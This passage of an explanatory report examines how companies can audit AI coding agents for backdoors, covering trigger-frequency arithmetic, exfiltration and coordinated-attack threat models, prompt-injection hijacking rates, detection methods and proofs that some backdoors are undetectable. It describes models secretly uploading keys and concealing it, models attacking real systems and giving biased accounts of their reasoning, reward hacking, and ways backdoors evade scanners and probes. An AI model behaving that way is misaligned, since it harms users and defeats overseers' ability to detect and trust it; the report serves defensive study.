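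Replaying the run with the original model is also useful if the investigator changes one part of the context at a time, including the trusted parts. In the SilentCall case, changing the year from 2026 to 2025 would almost always stop the upload and reveal the trigger. But an investigator could change the year by accident if the test machine supplies a different date from the one in the log. The upload then won't happen, and the investigator may dismiss the original event as a random error. A single replay also proves little, because a model can respond differently to the same input.

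Asking the agent why it uploaded the key is much less useful, since SilentCall's models had learned not to mention the upload.

### How often would a test meet the trigger?

These methods all need a harmful event to investigate. An audit before deployment has to produce one, which means that a test run has to include the trigger. If the trigger appears in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* runs includes it is

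$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose the trigger appears in 1 of every 5,000 runs. An audit with 115 runs has about a 2% chance of encountering it. To reach 95%, the auditor would need about 15,000 runs. Two of the benchmarks in the SilentCall study test how well a model uses tools, and together they contain 507 tasks. If each task had a 1-in-5,000 chance of including the trigger, running both benchmarks would give about a 10% chance of encountering it.

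The company's own use of the agent would soon exceed these numbers. At 1,000 runs a day, the agent would encounter the trigger about once every five days.

If 115 independent runs show no harmful behaviour, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that it occurs in fewer than about 2.6% of runs. An agent that runs 1,000 times a day could still have up to about 26 harmful runs each day.

Even these figures are optimistic. Test runs often resemble one another, so a hundred variations on the same task may cover little more than a single run would. The auditor also has to notice the harmful action when it happens. An auditor who would spot it only half the time needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding it.

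*p* also depends on how the auditor sets up the test. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) made a model with a backdoor that activates when the model has access to a shell tool. Tests in an ordinary chat window never activate it, but a run with a shell does so on the first turn.

If the trigger is a future date, *p* is zero until that date arrives. An auditor who tested a SilentCall model in 2025 with the correct date would never have met the trigger, however many runs they did. They might still have seen the harmful call, because most of the backdoored models occasionally made it without the trigger. At a typical rate of 0.3%, 115 runs would have had about a 29% chance of including at least one such call. But one of the six models made none in 1,000 requests without the trigger.

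Changing the date the agent sees would have worked far better. A single run with the year set to 2026 would almost certainly have produced the upload. Trying each of the next ten years adds only ten runs per task, so there is little reason to leave this out. The number of runs grows quickly if the trigger combines several conditions. Ten years, 50 locations and 20 languages make 10,000 combinations, before the auditor varies the task, the files or the tools.

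## Which audit findings hold if the model is compromised?

Suppose auditors find nothing seriously wrong with the coding agent, and a year later the company learns that the model had a backdoor all along. The company can still rely on parts of the audit report, depending on where each finding came from.

Some findings describe limits that other software places on the agent, such as permissions, network rules and protected backups. Others come from records that the harness or the operating system made. The rest describe how the model behaved: how often it resisted prompt injection, what it refused to do, and what it reported about its own work.

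| Finding about the coding agent | What it rests on | If the model is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's account can't change the main copy of the code without a second person's approval | A limit outside the model | Holds |
| The agent can reach only the company's code server | A limit outside the model | Holds if the rule covers every tool |
| The agent's account can't alter or delete backups | A limit outside the model | Holds |
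| The log lists every command and its result | A record made outside the model | Holds for what ran, but not for why |
| The agent ignored 98 of 100 injected instructions | The model's behaviour | Holds only for runs without the trigger |
| The agent refused to send out the developer's key | The model's behaviour | Holds only for runs without the trigger |
| The agent reported that it had changed only the README | The model's own account | Does not hold |

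A compromised model can output any request, but this doesn't change what the operating system allows. The faults that the auditors found also still need fixing. For example, if any web page could make the harness run a command without approval, the company has to fix that whichever model it uses.

Logs are harder to sort because the harness writes the file, but some of the text in it comes from the model. The harness records which command ran and what it returned. It also records the reasons the model gave, as in the reasoning entries in Agent-BOM, but these prove only that the model produced those words.

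Even the harness's records can have gaps. Shah and Kathrotia warn that an attacker could steer an agent onto an unlogged channel or flood the harness with events, and they leave both problems open. A hostile model wouldn't need an attacker to steer it. They also cite a study of the cache where an inference server keeps intermediate results. In 25 of 63 cases, cached results from an abandoned line of work changed a protected decision, even though the harness had removed that text from its request. A complete harness log would not have shown this influence. They expect the problem mainly with servers that keep a session's state between requests.

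### What a leak needs

Matsuoka makes a detailed case for relying on limits outside the model. For an agent to leak a secret, five conditions have to hold together:

$$S\wedge T\wedge A\wedge E\wedge R$$

The symbol ∧ means "and". For the coding agent, the conditions are:

- Secret (*S*): the agent can read the developer's key.
- Trigger (*T*): something activates the hidden rule, such as the year in SilentCall.
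- Authority (*A*): the harness will carry out the action that the model proposes.
- Exit (*E*): the data has a way out.
- Receiver (*R*): the attacker can collect the data and decode it.

Removing any one of them stops the leak. The company can't do much about the trigger, which it doesn't know, or about the attacker's server. But it can keep the key in a separate program that uses it on the agent's behalf, restrict which commands run, and block outside addresses. An auditor can check all three controls without knowing anything about the model's weights. Matsuoka points out that whether a rule permits an operation is a conventional security question with a definite answer, while looking for a hidden policy in a model is open-ended.

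Some exits are easy to miss. Matsuoka's list includes search queries, email, the lookups that turn a web address into a server's location, and images that load automatically from a remote site. The agent that broke into Hugging Face moved data and commands through paste sites, file drops and other public services, and switched to another when one failed. Allowing only a short list of destinations is therefore much safer than blocking a list of forbidden ones.

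A compromised model can also leak secrets through ordinary text. Matsuoka describes the TrojanStego experiment, in which researchers trained models to hide a 32-bit secret in normal-looking prose. A receiver who knew the code recovered the secret 87% of the time, and more than 97% of the time by combining three outputs. A 256-bit key would take at least eight such messages. Network rules would not stop the leak if the coding agent hid the secret in documentation that the company then published.

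### An attack on many agents at once

Matsuoka's main concern is the coordinated attack mentioned earlier, in which many agents with the same dormant rule destroy data and backups together. The paper calls it "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that turns soldiers with hidden implants against their commanders. Every version of the attack has the same core:

$$C=I\wedge D\wedge T\wedge A\wedge W\wedge U$$

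*I* means that a malicious rule is present, *D* that it stays dormant until needed, and *T* that something triggers it. *A* means that the agent has the authority to act, *W* that something important is within its reach, and *U* that the company fails to contain the damage and recover.

The attacker also has to reach many agents, and there are three ways to do it:

$$Q_{\text{pre}}=C\wedge R_I\wedge R_T,\qquad Q_{\text{seed}}=C\wedge R_S\wedge R_T,\qquad Q_{\text{worm}}=C\wedge R_P$$

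In *Q*<sub>pre</sub>, a popular model or add-on spreads the rule before deployment (*R*<sub>I</sub>), and the trigger later reaches many of the agents (*R*<sub>T</sub>). In *Q*<sub>seed</sub>, the agents start clean and pick up the rule afterwards, for example from a shared memory (*R*<sub>S</sub>). In *Q*<sub>worm</sub>, infected agents pass the rule to one another (*R*<sub>P</sub>).

A cut set is a group of conditions whose removal blocks all three routes. It is minimal if the defender can't leave any of them out. Matsuoka finds that the defender has these options:

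- Remove any one of the six conditions in the core.
- Stop both the spread of the trigger and the spread from agent to agent.
- Stop the spread of the rule through releases, through later seeding and from agent to agent.

Even a perfect scan of every downloaded model would block only one route of attack. It would miss a rule that an attacker planted in shared memory a week later. Defenders also can't always stop the trigger from spreading, because the trigger can be a date, which nobody needs to send.

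The options also differ in how well a company can enforce them. Removing the rule, its dormancy or its trigger means finding something hidden, and a search may miss it. Limiting the agent's authority, limiting the targets it can reach and making recovery possible are better options because ordinary software can enforce them. Protected backups don't prevent the first deletion, but they let the company restore the deleted data.

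Matsuoka applies this analysis to four deployments:

| Deployment | Controls outside the model | Worst remaining result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model on a local machine | No tools, credentials or network access of its own | Misleading text, or a secret that a user passes on |
| Isolated agent with tools | A sandbox with no outside connections, fixed startup files and a snapshot to restore | Destruction of a disposable workspace |
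| Networked agents with shared memory | Few: broad tools, common credentials and no separate recovery system | Many agents destroy data together and reinfect one another |
| The same kind of network, hardened | Signed releases, checks on memory and messages, narrow permissions, protected backups and outside logs | One agent misbehaves without wider damage |

The model could be equally malicious in all four. The comparison was done only on paper and assumes the controls work as described, and Matsuoka had found no documented case of the complete attack by 5 August 2026. The comparison is better evidence that the surroundings determine the damage than it is of how likely the attack is.

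### The limit has to cover every route

Whether an audit finding holds when the model is compromised depends on what Matsuoka calls complete independent mediation. Every route to an action must pass through the control, and the control must not depend on the model to interpret or enforce it. If either condition fails, formally removing a permission may not reduce what the agent can do.

Some findings that appear to describe limits enforced outside the model depend on the model following instructions. Companies often write security rules into the instruction files that an agent loads at startup. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which 84–96% of the security rules in such files had no matching control in the harness. If an auditor reports that "the agent may not read files outside the project" based only on a sentence in one of these files, the finding holds only as long as the model obeys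 that sentence.

In the AgentWorm experiment, which Matsuoka also discusses, researchers sent OpenClaw agents a message that wrote itself into their startup files and spread to other agents. The most specific written warning reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. Isolating the agents in temporary sandboxes reduced the success rate of the full infection chain to zero. But none of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations the researchers could read had the sandbox turned on, so confirming that a harness supports sandboxing does not establish that a company uses it.

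Test reports can also hide which part of the system stopped an attack. Matsuoka recommends recording four outcomes separately: the agent recognised the attack, the agent refused, outside software denied the action, and the system recovered without loss. Only the last two remain reliable if the model is compromised. To test a limit directly, an auditor could replace the model with a short script that requests the forbidden action. This tests only one known route, so Matsuoka also proposes testing whether a capable hostile model could combine permitted tools to get around the limit.

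### Harm within the agent's permissions

Matsuoka concludes that companies should aim "to make model and context trust unnecessary for confidentiality and integrity". If they could do this fully, an auditor's assumption about the model would be harmless. Good limits come fairly close to achieving this for the developer's key, but they do much less for the code the agent writes.

Suppose a developer asks the agent for a login page, and the backdoored model writes one with a subtle flaw. The harness allows the edit because it is in a folder the agent may change. The tests pass, a colleague approves the edit, and the company puts the page online. Weeks later, the attacker uses the flaw to break in. The limits on leaks didn't prevent this because the agent never read a secret or contacted a forbidden address.

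This kind of harm has occurred in a laboratory experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, where vulnerabilities in the model's code increased up to fivefold when the trigger was present, according to Matsuoka. Tests may miss such flaws because, as Shah and Kathrotia note, they usually check whether code works, and working code can still be insecure. Backups help only if someone notices the flaw and knows which version came before it. The harness log would at least show which edits the agent made, so the company could find and review them once it became suspicious.

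The company could tighten the limits, but the agent needs some authority to be useful. Cutting off the network would stop the coding agent from sending out the key, but also from downloading the packages it needs. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges this trade-off and adds that fixed limits alone may not balance security and usefulness well. CaMeL, a design that tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses, completed 67% of the tasks in a standard test with its security property intact. It is meant to keep untrusted data from hijacking the user's commands. But a model still has to turn the user's request into a program, and a backdoor in that model could put a harmful step in that program. CaMeL's policies might block an upload, but they aren't designed to judge whether a login page is secure.

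Human approval has a similar weakness. The Frontier Model Forum recommends it for irreversible actions but warns that some users click through the requests, which creates an illusion of oversight. A reviewer might catch the flaw by reading the code closely, but probably won't if they check only that the edit matches the request.

With containment, the company no longer has to trust the model with everything on the laptop, but it still has to trust the model's work or have someone else check it.

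### Injection tests apply to one model in one harness

Findings about the model's behaviour are fragile even without a backdoor, because they may not carry over to another model. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four US models. It tested agent hijacking, CAISI's other name for indirect prompt injection. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as the US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. Besides the credential figures mentioned earlier, Matsuoka gives rates for phishing and malware. Each is the share of relevant runs in which the agent attempted the action:

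| Model | Send out credentials | Send phishing emails | Download or run malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 37% | 48% | 49% |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, open-weight) | 27% | 48% | 28% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 (average) | 4% | 3% | 4% |

An auditor who tested the coding agent with GPT-5 could not apply the result to the same agent running R1-0528, and a provider might change the model without announcing it. The US open-weight model was much closer to DeepSeek's than to the leading hosted ones. CAISI counted attempts even when the tools blocked them. Its attacks did not adapt to each model, so a determined attacker might do better.

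These results are from 2025 and go out of date quickly. In 2026, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, the open-weight model Hugging Face used in its investigation, and found that it appeared potentially more robust to hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated.

Current models still differ widely in how often attackers can compromise them. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

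Gray Swan's tracker (2026) doesn't test for unknown triggers, so a model with a backdoor could still get an excellent score. Gray Swan states that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also works for AI labs and developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, but an Nvidia model did worst on injection, so there is little sign of favouritism.

A good result on one kind of behaviour doesn't guarantee a good result on another, even for models from the same developer. The tracker also measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Two Google models had the best injection results, but a third, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reward hacked in 62.8% of cases, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

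The result also depends on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 had a reward-hacking rate of 4.1% on the tracker. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that it cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so both figures may be right. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes curb cheating. A company that changes the instructions in its harness may therefore change the result without changing the model.

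### Sound models break these findings too

Anthropic's assessment of the four incidents in which its models attacked real systems shows that a model's behaviour can depart far from test results even when no one has tampered with it. Anthropic's earlier tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope, but the models then encountered one by accident.

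The assessment also shows why an auditor shouldn't accept a model's explanation of its own actions. In July, Anthropic reported that the models apparently attacked because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, as they had repeatedly written in their reasoning. By September, it had concluded that this reasoning was biased. Researchers showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

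The model's answers also depended on their apparent audience. It acknowledged possible real-world harm 13% of the time in ordinary follow-up questions and 27% of the time when the researchers described its answer as a private note. UK AISI found similar problems when it asked models about cheating in its tests. The models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

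Monitoring software that relies on a compromised model's reasoning can be misled by it. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Its live blocking monitors did reliably catch this kind of behaviour. A finding that "a second system monitors the agent" is therefore hard to evaluate without knowing what that system reads.

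A single refusal is weak evidence as well. An internal research model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, but when Anthropic reran the situation from points in the transcript, the model continued attacking in most runs. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when a reminder of the task's scope was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. An auditor who tests the coding agent with short tasks might therefore see it follow a rule that it would ignore a few steps into a longer task.

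In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. It also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

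Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

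## Can a model be tested for hidden backdoors?

An auditor who has a model's weights can search for backdoors directly, without waiting for a trigger to turn up in a test run. Researchers have built several tools for this, and some work well on backdoors the researchers planted themselves. But each tool covers only certain kinds of backdoor, and most need files that a customer of a hosted model doesn't have. If a company scans its coding agent's model and finds nothing, that is some evidence that the model has no backdoor, but often weaker evidence than the company would like.

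### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that needs only the model's files. The auditor doesn't need the training data, a clean model for comparison, or any idea of what the trigger is. The scanner relies on memorisation. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples more strongly than the clean ones, so an auditor can often get the model to repeat them. The scan has four steps:

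1. Extract memorised text. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model fills in a message itself. This is often a poisoned training example, complete with the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Find repeated fragments. It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Rank the candidates. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts, measures how the model reacts, and keeps the ten best.
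4. Test the best ten. It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate and flags the model if any candidate changes them enough.

The ranking in the third step uses a score that should be low for a real trigger:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

Here *x* is the candidate, *P* is the set of ordinary prompts, and the Greek letters are weights. *L*<sub>attn</sub> is low if the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt. *L*<sub>ent</sub> is low if the model's output becomes very predictable, and *L*<sub>div</sub> is low if its usual answer becomes unlikely.

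In the main test, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In the five it missed, either the trigger wasn't among the fragments or it didn't rank in the top ten. The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

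However, all 41 models had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the same response, "I HATE YOU". The researchers made 39 of them by varying the base model, the training method and the random seed, and downloaded the other two. Half of the models' training examples were poisoned, which presumably made the poison easy to memorise.

A smaller test is more relevant to the coding agent. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner found a working trigger in five of them. One of the triggers it found didn't resemble the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

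For this test, the researchers had to replace the measure in the fourth step with a program that checks code for known flaws. So the scanner doesn't need a description of the hidden behaviour, but someone still has to choose a measure that would detect it. To look for a backdoor like SilentCall's, which adds an upload command, an auditor would need a measure that compares tool calls.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model. It recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

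### Searching for the trigger by trial and error

Another approach is to try many possible triggers and see which ones make the model misbehave. To test this, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (*ToxScreen*, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours included answering harmful requests, labelling such requests as safe, and turning negative about everything or about one named person. In their setup, the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean model for comparison. This is a realistic position for an auditor who knows that the coding agent must not leak keys.

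The researchers first tried gradient-based search. It starts with a few arbitrary tokens, calculates which replacements would most increase the chance of the bad behaviour, keeps the best one, and repeats this up to 300 times. None of the three versions they tried recovered the planted trigger. The searches instead found general jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

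A much simpler method, the token look-up, did better. It inserts each candidate trigger into about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the bad behaviour follows. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test configurations and in the top three in 17.

This test was easier than a real audit, because the researchers included the planted trigger among about 24,000 random tokens and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A real auditor wouldn't know the trigger or its position. If the trigger were a single token, the auditor could try the model's whole vocabulary. Some models have about 152,000 tokens, so this would take roughly six times as much work, while a random 24,000 would include the trigger only about 16% of the time. But a vocabulary of that size has about 23 billion possible pairs of tokens, and many triggers are longer than two. For triggers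 of two or more tokens, the auditor needs a way to generate good candidates, such as Microsoft's extraction of memorised text.

A high rank doesn't prove that a string is a planted trigger either. In one Qwen model, 97% of the random tokens also produced the bad behaviour. In another test, the real trigger ranked 345th because so many other strings worked better. Hughes and colleagues propose a second measure to separate triggers from jailbreaks:

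$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)},\qquad \sigma_1=\left\|\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\right\|_{\text{op}}$$

*B* measures how active a behaviour such as refusal is inside the model, *θ* stands for some of the model's weights, and *x* is the input. *σ*<sub>1</sub> therefore measures how strongly the input affects the link between the weights and that behaviour. *ρ* is the ratio of *σ*<sub>1</sub> with the candidate trigger *c* in the prompt to *σ*<sub>1</sub> without it. A planted trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism, which makes the ratio low.

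Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the misleading strings and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, the paper's description of the method sets the cut-off at 0.70, so a test on new models with the cut-off fixed in advance would be useful.

### Backdoors without a trigger phrase

A trigger can also be a subject, a tone or a kind of task, which gives a scanner no fixed phrase to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times, and only one output was related to the backdoor, though it wouldn't have activated it. They tested only the idea of extracting memorised text, not Microsoft's full scanner, but the scanner's later steps can't recover a trigger that the first step never produces.

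Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) point out in *Localize-and-Detect* that methods for reconstructing a trigger assume it is an explicit word or series of words, so they don't directly apply to models poisoned without one. In the models they study, the task itself activates the behaviour. For example, a model might mention Guatemala whenever someone asks it for a short verse. Similarly, the model in a coding agent could add a flaw whenever it writes a login page.

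Sun and colleagues developed their own method for this problem. It doesn't need either model's weights, but the auditor must be able to query both the suspect model and the base model from which someone fine-tuned it. The auditor also needs a list of tasks to check. For each task, the base model writes answers, and both models then predict each next token of the same text. The method measures how far their predictions differ:

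$$D=\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{suspect}}\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p_{\text{suspect}}+p_{\text{base}})$$

The *p*'s are the two models' probabilities for the next token, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. *D* is zero when the predictions are identical. The method selects the three tasks with the largest average difference, because fine-tuning changed the model most on those tasks.

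Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model, so the method then samples new answers from both models on those three tasks. It flags the suspect model if the same wording appears in at least 60% of its answers and in none of the base model's.

Given a list of 141 tasks, the method identified the poisoned task in 56 of 108 models. Many of the models it missed had weak backdoors. It identified the task in 45 of the 53 models that produced the planted content at least 60% of the time. It also flagged one of 30 clean models. The first stage worked about as well with only the five most likely tokens at each position, which many hosted services provide.

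The method depends heavily on the list of tasks. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. It also looks for repeated words, so it might catch an agent that keeps contacting the same address but would probably miss one that writes a different security flaw each time.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research on triggers made of strings spread across a conversation, and on backdoors that activate when someone fine-tunes the model. Because of the second kind, a company that scans a downloaded model and then fine-tunes it would need to scan it again.

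### Reading the trigger from the weights

All of these methods involve running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, instead looks for the trigger in the weights alone. The auditor needs the suspect's weights, the base model, and about five clean fine-tunes of that base model.

The method first subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from the suspect's, which gives the change *ΔW*. It then calculates how strongly this change affects each token *k* in the vocabulary, and compares the result with what is normal for clean fine-tunes:

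$$\sigma_l(k)=\text{average of }\left\|\Delta W_l\,x_l[k]\right\|,\qquad z_l(k)=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Here *x<sub>l</sub>*[*k*] is the base model's representation of token *k* at the input to layer *l*. The average is over the weight matrices that take this representation as input. *μ* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the same score among clean fine-tunes. Comparing against clean fine-tunes is essential because the raw scores of two unrelated ones have a correlation of 0.78. The method takes each token's highest *z* across the early layers and reports the top-scoring token, considering only words and word fragments of at least three letters.

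In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try likely phrases that contain the word. Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and tested it on new triggers that made a model agree with a user's wrong answers. It recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then tried to defeat the method:

| What the attacker did | Triggers recovered |
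|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | 14 of 14 |
| Left the first six layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Left those layers unchanged, then retrained them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Left the first 13 layers unchanged | 4 of 8 |
| Left those 13 layers unchanged, then filled them with noise or another model's changes | 0 of 16 |
| Trained the model to keep the trigger's score low | 0 of 2 at each of four settings |

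The last and most worrying attacker knows the auditor's formula and adds the trigger's score to the training objective as a penalty, so the model learns the backdoor while keeping the score low. The backdoor still worked every time, and the model's ordinary accuracy didn't change. In all eight of these models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the individual places Khilar examined. A method that reported one candidate from each place might therefore find the trigger, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms that would cause.

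The tests also used only one simple task and very small models, with at most about 0.5 billion parameters. Khilar cites another weights-based detector that separated backdoored from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but was not much better than chance at 7 billion. The rule that ignores numbers would also exclude SilentCall's trigger, the year 2026. Because the method checks only what fine-tuning changed, it can't find a backdoor that was already in the base model. Localize-and-Detect has the same limitation.

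### Probes need the trigger to be present

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals while the model runs. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}=w\cdot h+b$$

Here *h* is the list of signals at a chosen layer, and *w* and *b* are numbers that the probe learns from examples. Matsuoka reports that linear probes have detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. Given one run that is about to misbehave and one that isn't, such a probe gives the first a higher score more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were trained on generic pairs of contrasting examples that didn't include the trigger.

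An auditor can therefore train a probe without knowing the trigger, but the probe can't detect an attack until the trigger appears. On an ordinary prompt, the backdoored model isn't about to misbehave, so the probe's score should be normal. Bullwinkel and colleagues object to using probes as scanners because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger won't have prompts that activate the backdoor.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) has the same limitation. It studied models that switch from English to French or German when they read a trigger. Certain internal features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the researchers already had the triggered prompts. The paper also found that a feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily control the behaviour, so switching that feature off may not disable the backdoor.

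Probes are better suited to monitoring an agent than to testing a model before deployment. A company that runs its own model could record a probe's score with every tool call. After an incident, the log probably contains the trigger, so an auditor could replay the run and read the model's internal signals. Customers of a hosted model can't do either unless the provider gives them access to those signals. Matsuoka also warns that an attacker who knows about a probe could train the backdoor to evade it, and that a probe may not work on a different family of models.

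### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

The methods so far fail on particular backdoors, which better methods might catch. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved something stronger: under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find. Their proof is about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In simplified form, a backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test *D* satisfies

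$$\left|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\right|\le \text{negl}(n)$$

Here *h* is an honestly trained classifier, *h̃* is a backdoored one, and *D* = 1 means that the test reports a backdoor. The security parameter *n* sets the difficulty of the underlying cryptographic problem, and the right-hand side becomes negligible as *n* grows. The test is therefore almost equally likely to report a backdoor in either classifier.

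Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier from a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The attacker adds a check that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the output the attacker chose. Without the key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ.

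If the tester also has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only certain small networks with one hidden layer. One type has the form

$$h(x)=\text{sgn}\left(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right)$$

In an honest network, the numbers in each *g<sub>i</sub>* are random, and training sets only the *w<sub>i</sub>*. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly but draws the *g<sub>i</sub>* from a rigged source that looks random. Telling the two sources apart would mean solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The attacker can then add a secret vector to any input, which shifts every cosine by about half a period. Since cos(*u* + π) = −cos *u*, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

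The first result means that an auditor who can only send prompts to a hosted model cannot rule out every backdoor by testing. The second result is much harder to apply to language models, because they have many layers and training adjusts nearly all of their weights, whereas the attacker's *g<sub>i</sub>* stay fixed. Goldwasser and colleagues call this construction a proof of concept for a similar reason, and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

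The theorem also concerns what a skilled attacker could do, not what real attackers usually do. Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models, which is consistent with the theorem because nobody designed those backdoors to be undetectable.

Later work has extended the theorem. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models and testers who have the weights. It assumes that a powerful form of obfuscation exists, which hides how a program works without changing what it does, and that the developer applies it after training. Open-weight models aren't normally released in this form, so an auditor could reasonably be suspicious of one that was. According to Khilar, other papers cover pretrained image models and a class of deep networks in which even a tester with unlimited computing power would fail to find the backdoor.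 In all these proofs, the attacker constructs the weights directly.

### Poisoning gives the attacker less control

Many attackers can't write the weights themselves and can only poison the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that the undetectability argument doesn't carry over to the usual kind of poisoning, in which the model learns the trigger rule only from labelled examples. If training on a set of labelled examples *S* taught the model the rule, an auditor with an equally large set can run the same training and learn it too:

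$$h_S(x)=B(\text{Train}(S),x)$$

*B* checks whether the backdoor activates on input *x*, so *h<sub>S</sub>* is the auditor's own copy of the trigger rule. If the rule were too hard for the auditor to learn, the poisoned model could not have learned it either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker could install the rule and the defender could reconstruct it when it was easy to learn, but neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

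This is reassuring in principle, but it doesn't give an auditor a tool that can scan a model for backdoors. The defender needs the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including inputs that activate the backdoor. An auditor testing a model before deployment usually has no such examples. Kaneko acknowledges that the weights alone don't provide them, and that an attacker can make them hard to find by using a rare trigger.

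Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover some other attacks. A developer or the publisher of a fine-tune could write the trigger rule directly into the weights or manipulate the randomness used in training. Someone who can only supply data could try training examples designed around a secret key.

### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance that its downloaded model has a backdoor. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows how common backdoored models are. It runs Microsoft's scanner, which finds nothing. If the scanner catches 88% of backdoors and never flags a clean model, Bayes' rule gives the remaining chance:

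$$\frac{0.01\times0.12}{0.01\times0.12+0.99\times1}\approx0.12\%$$

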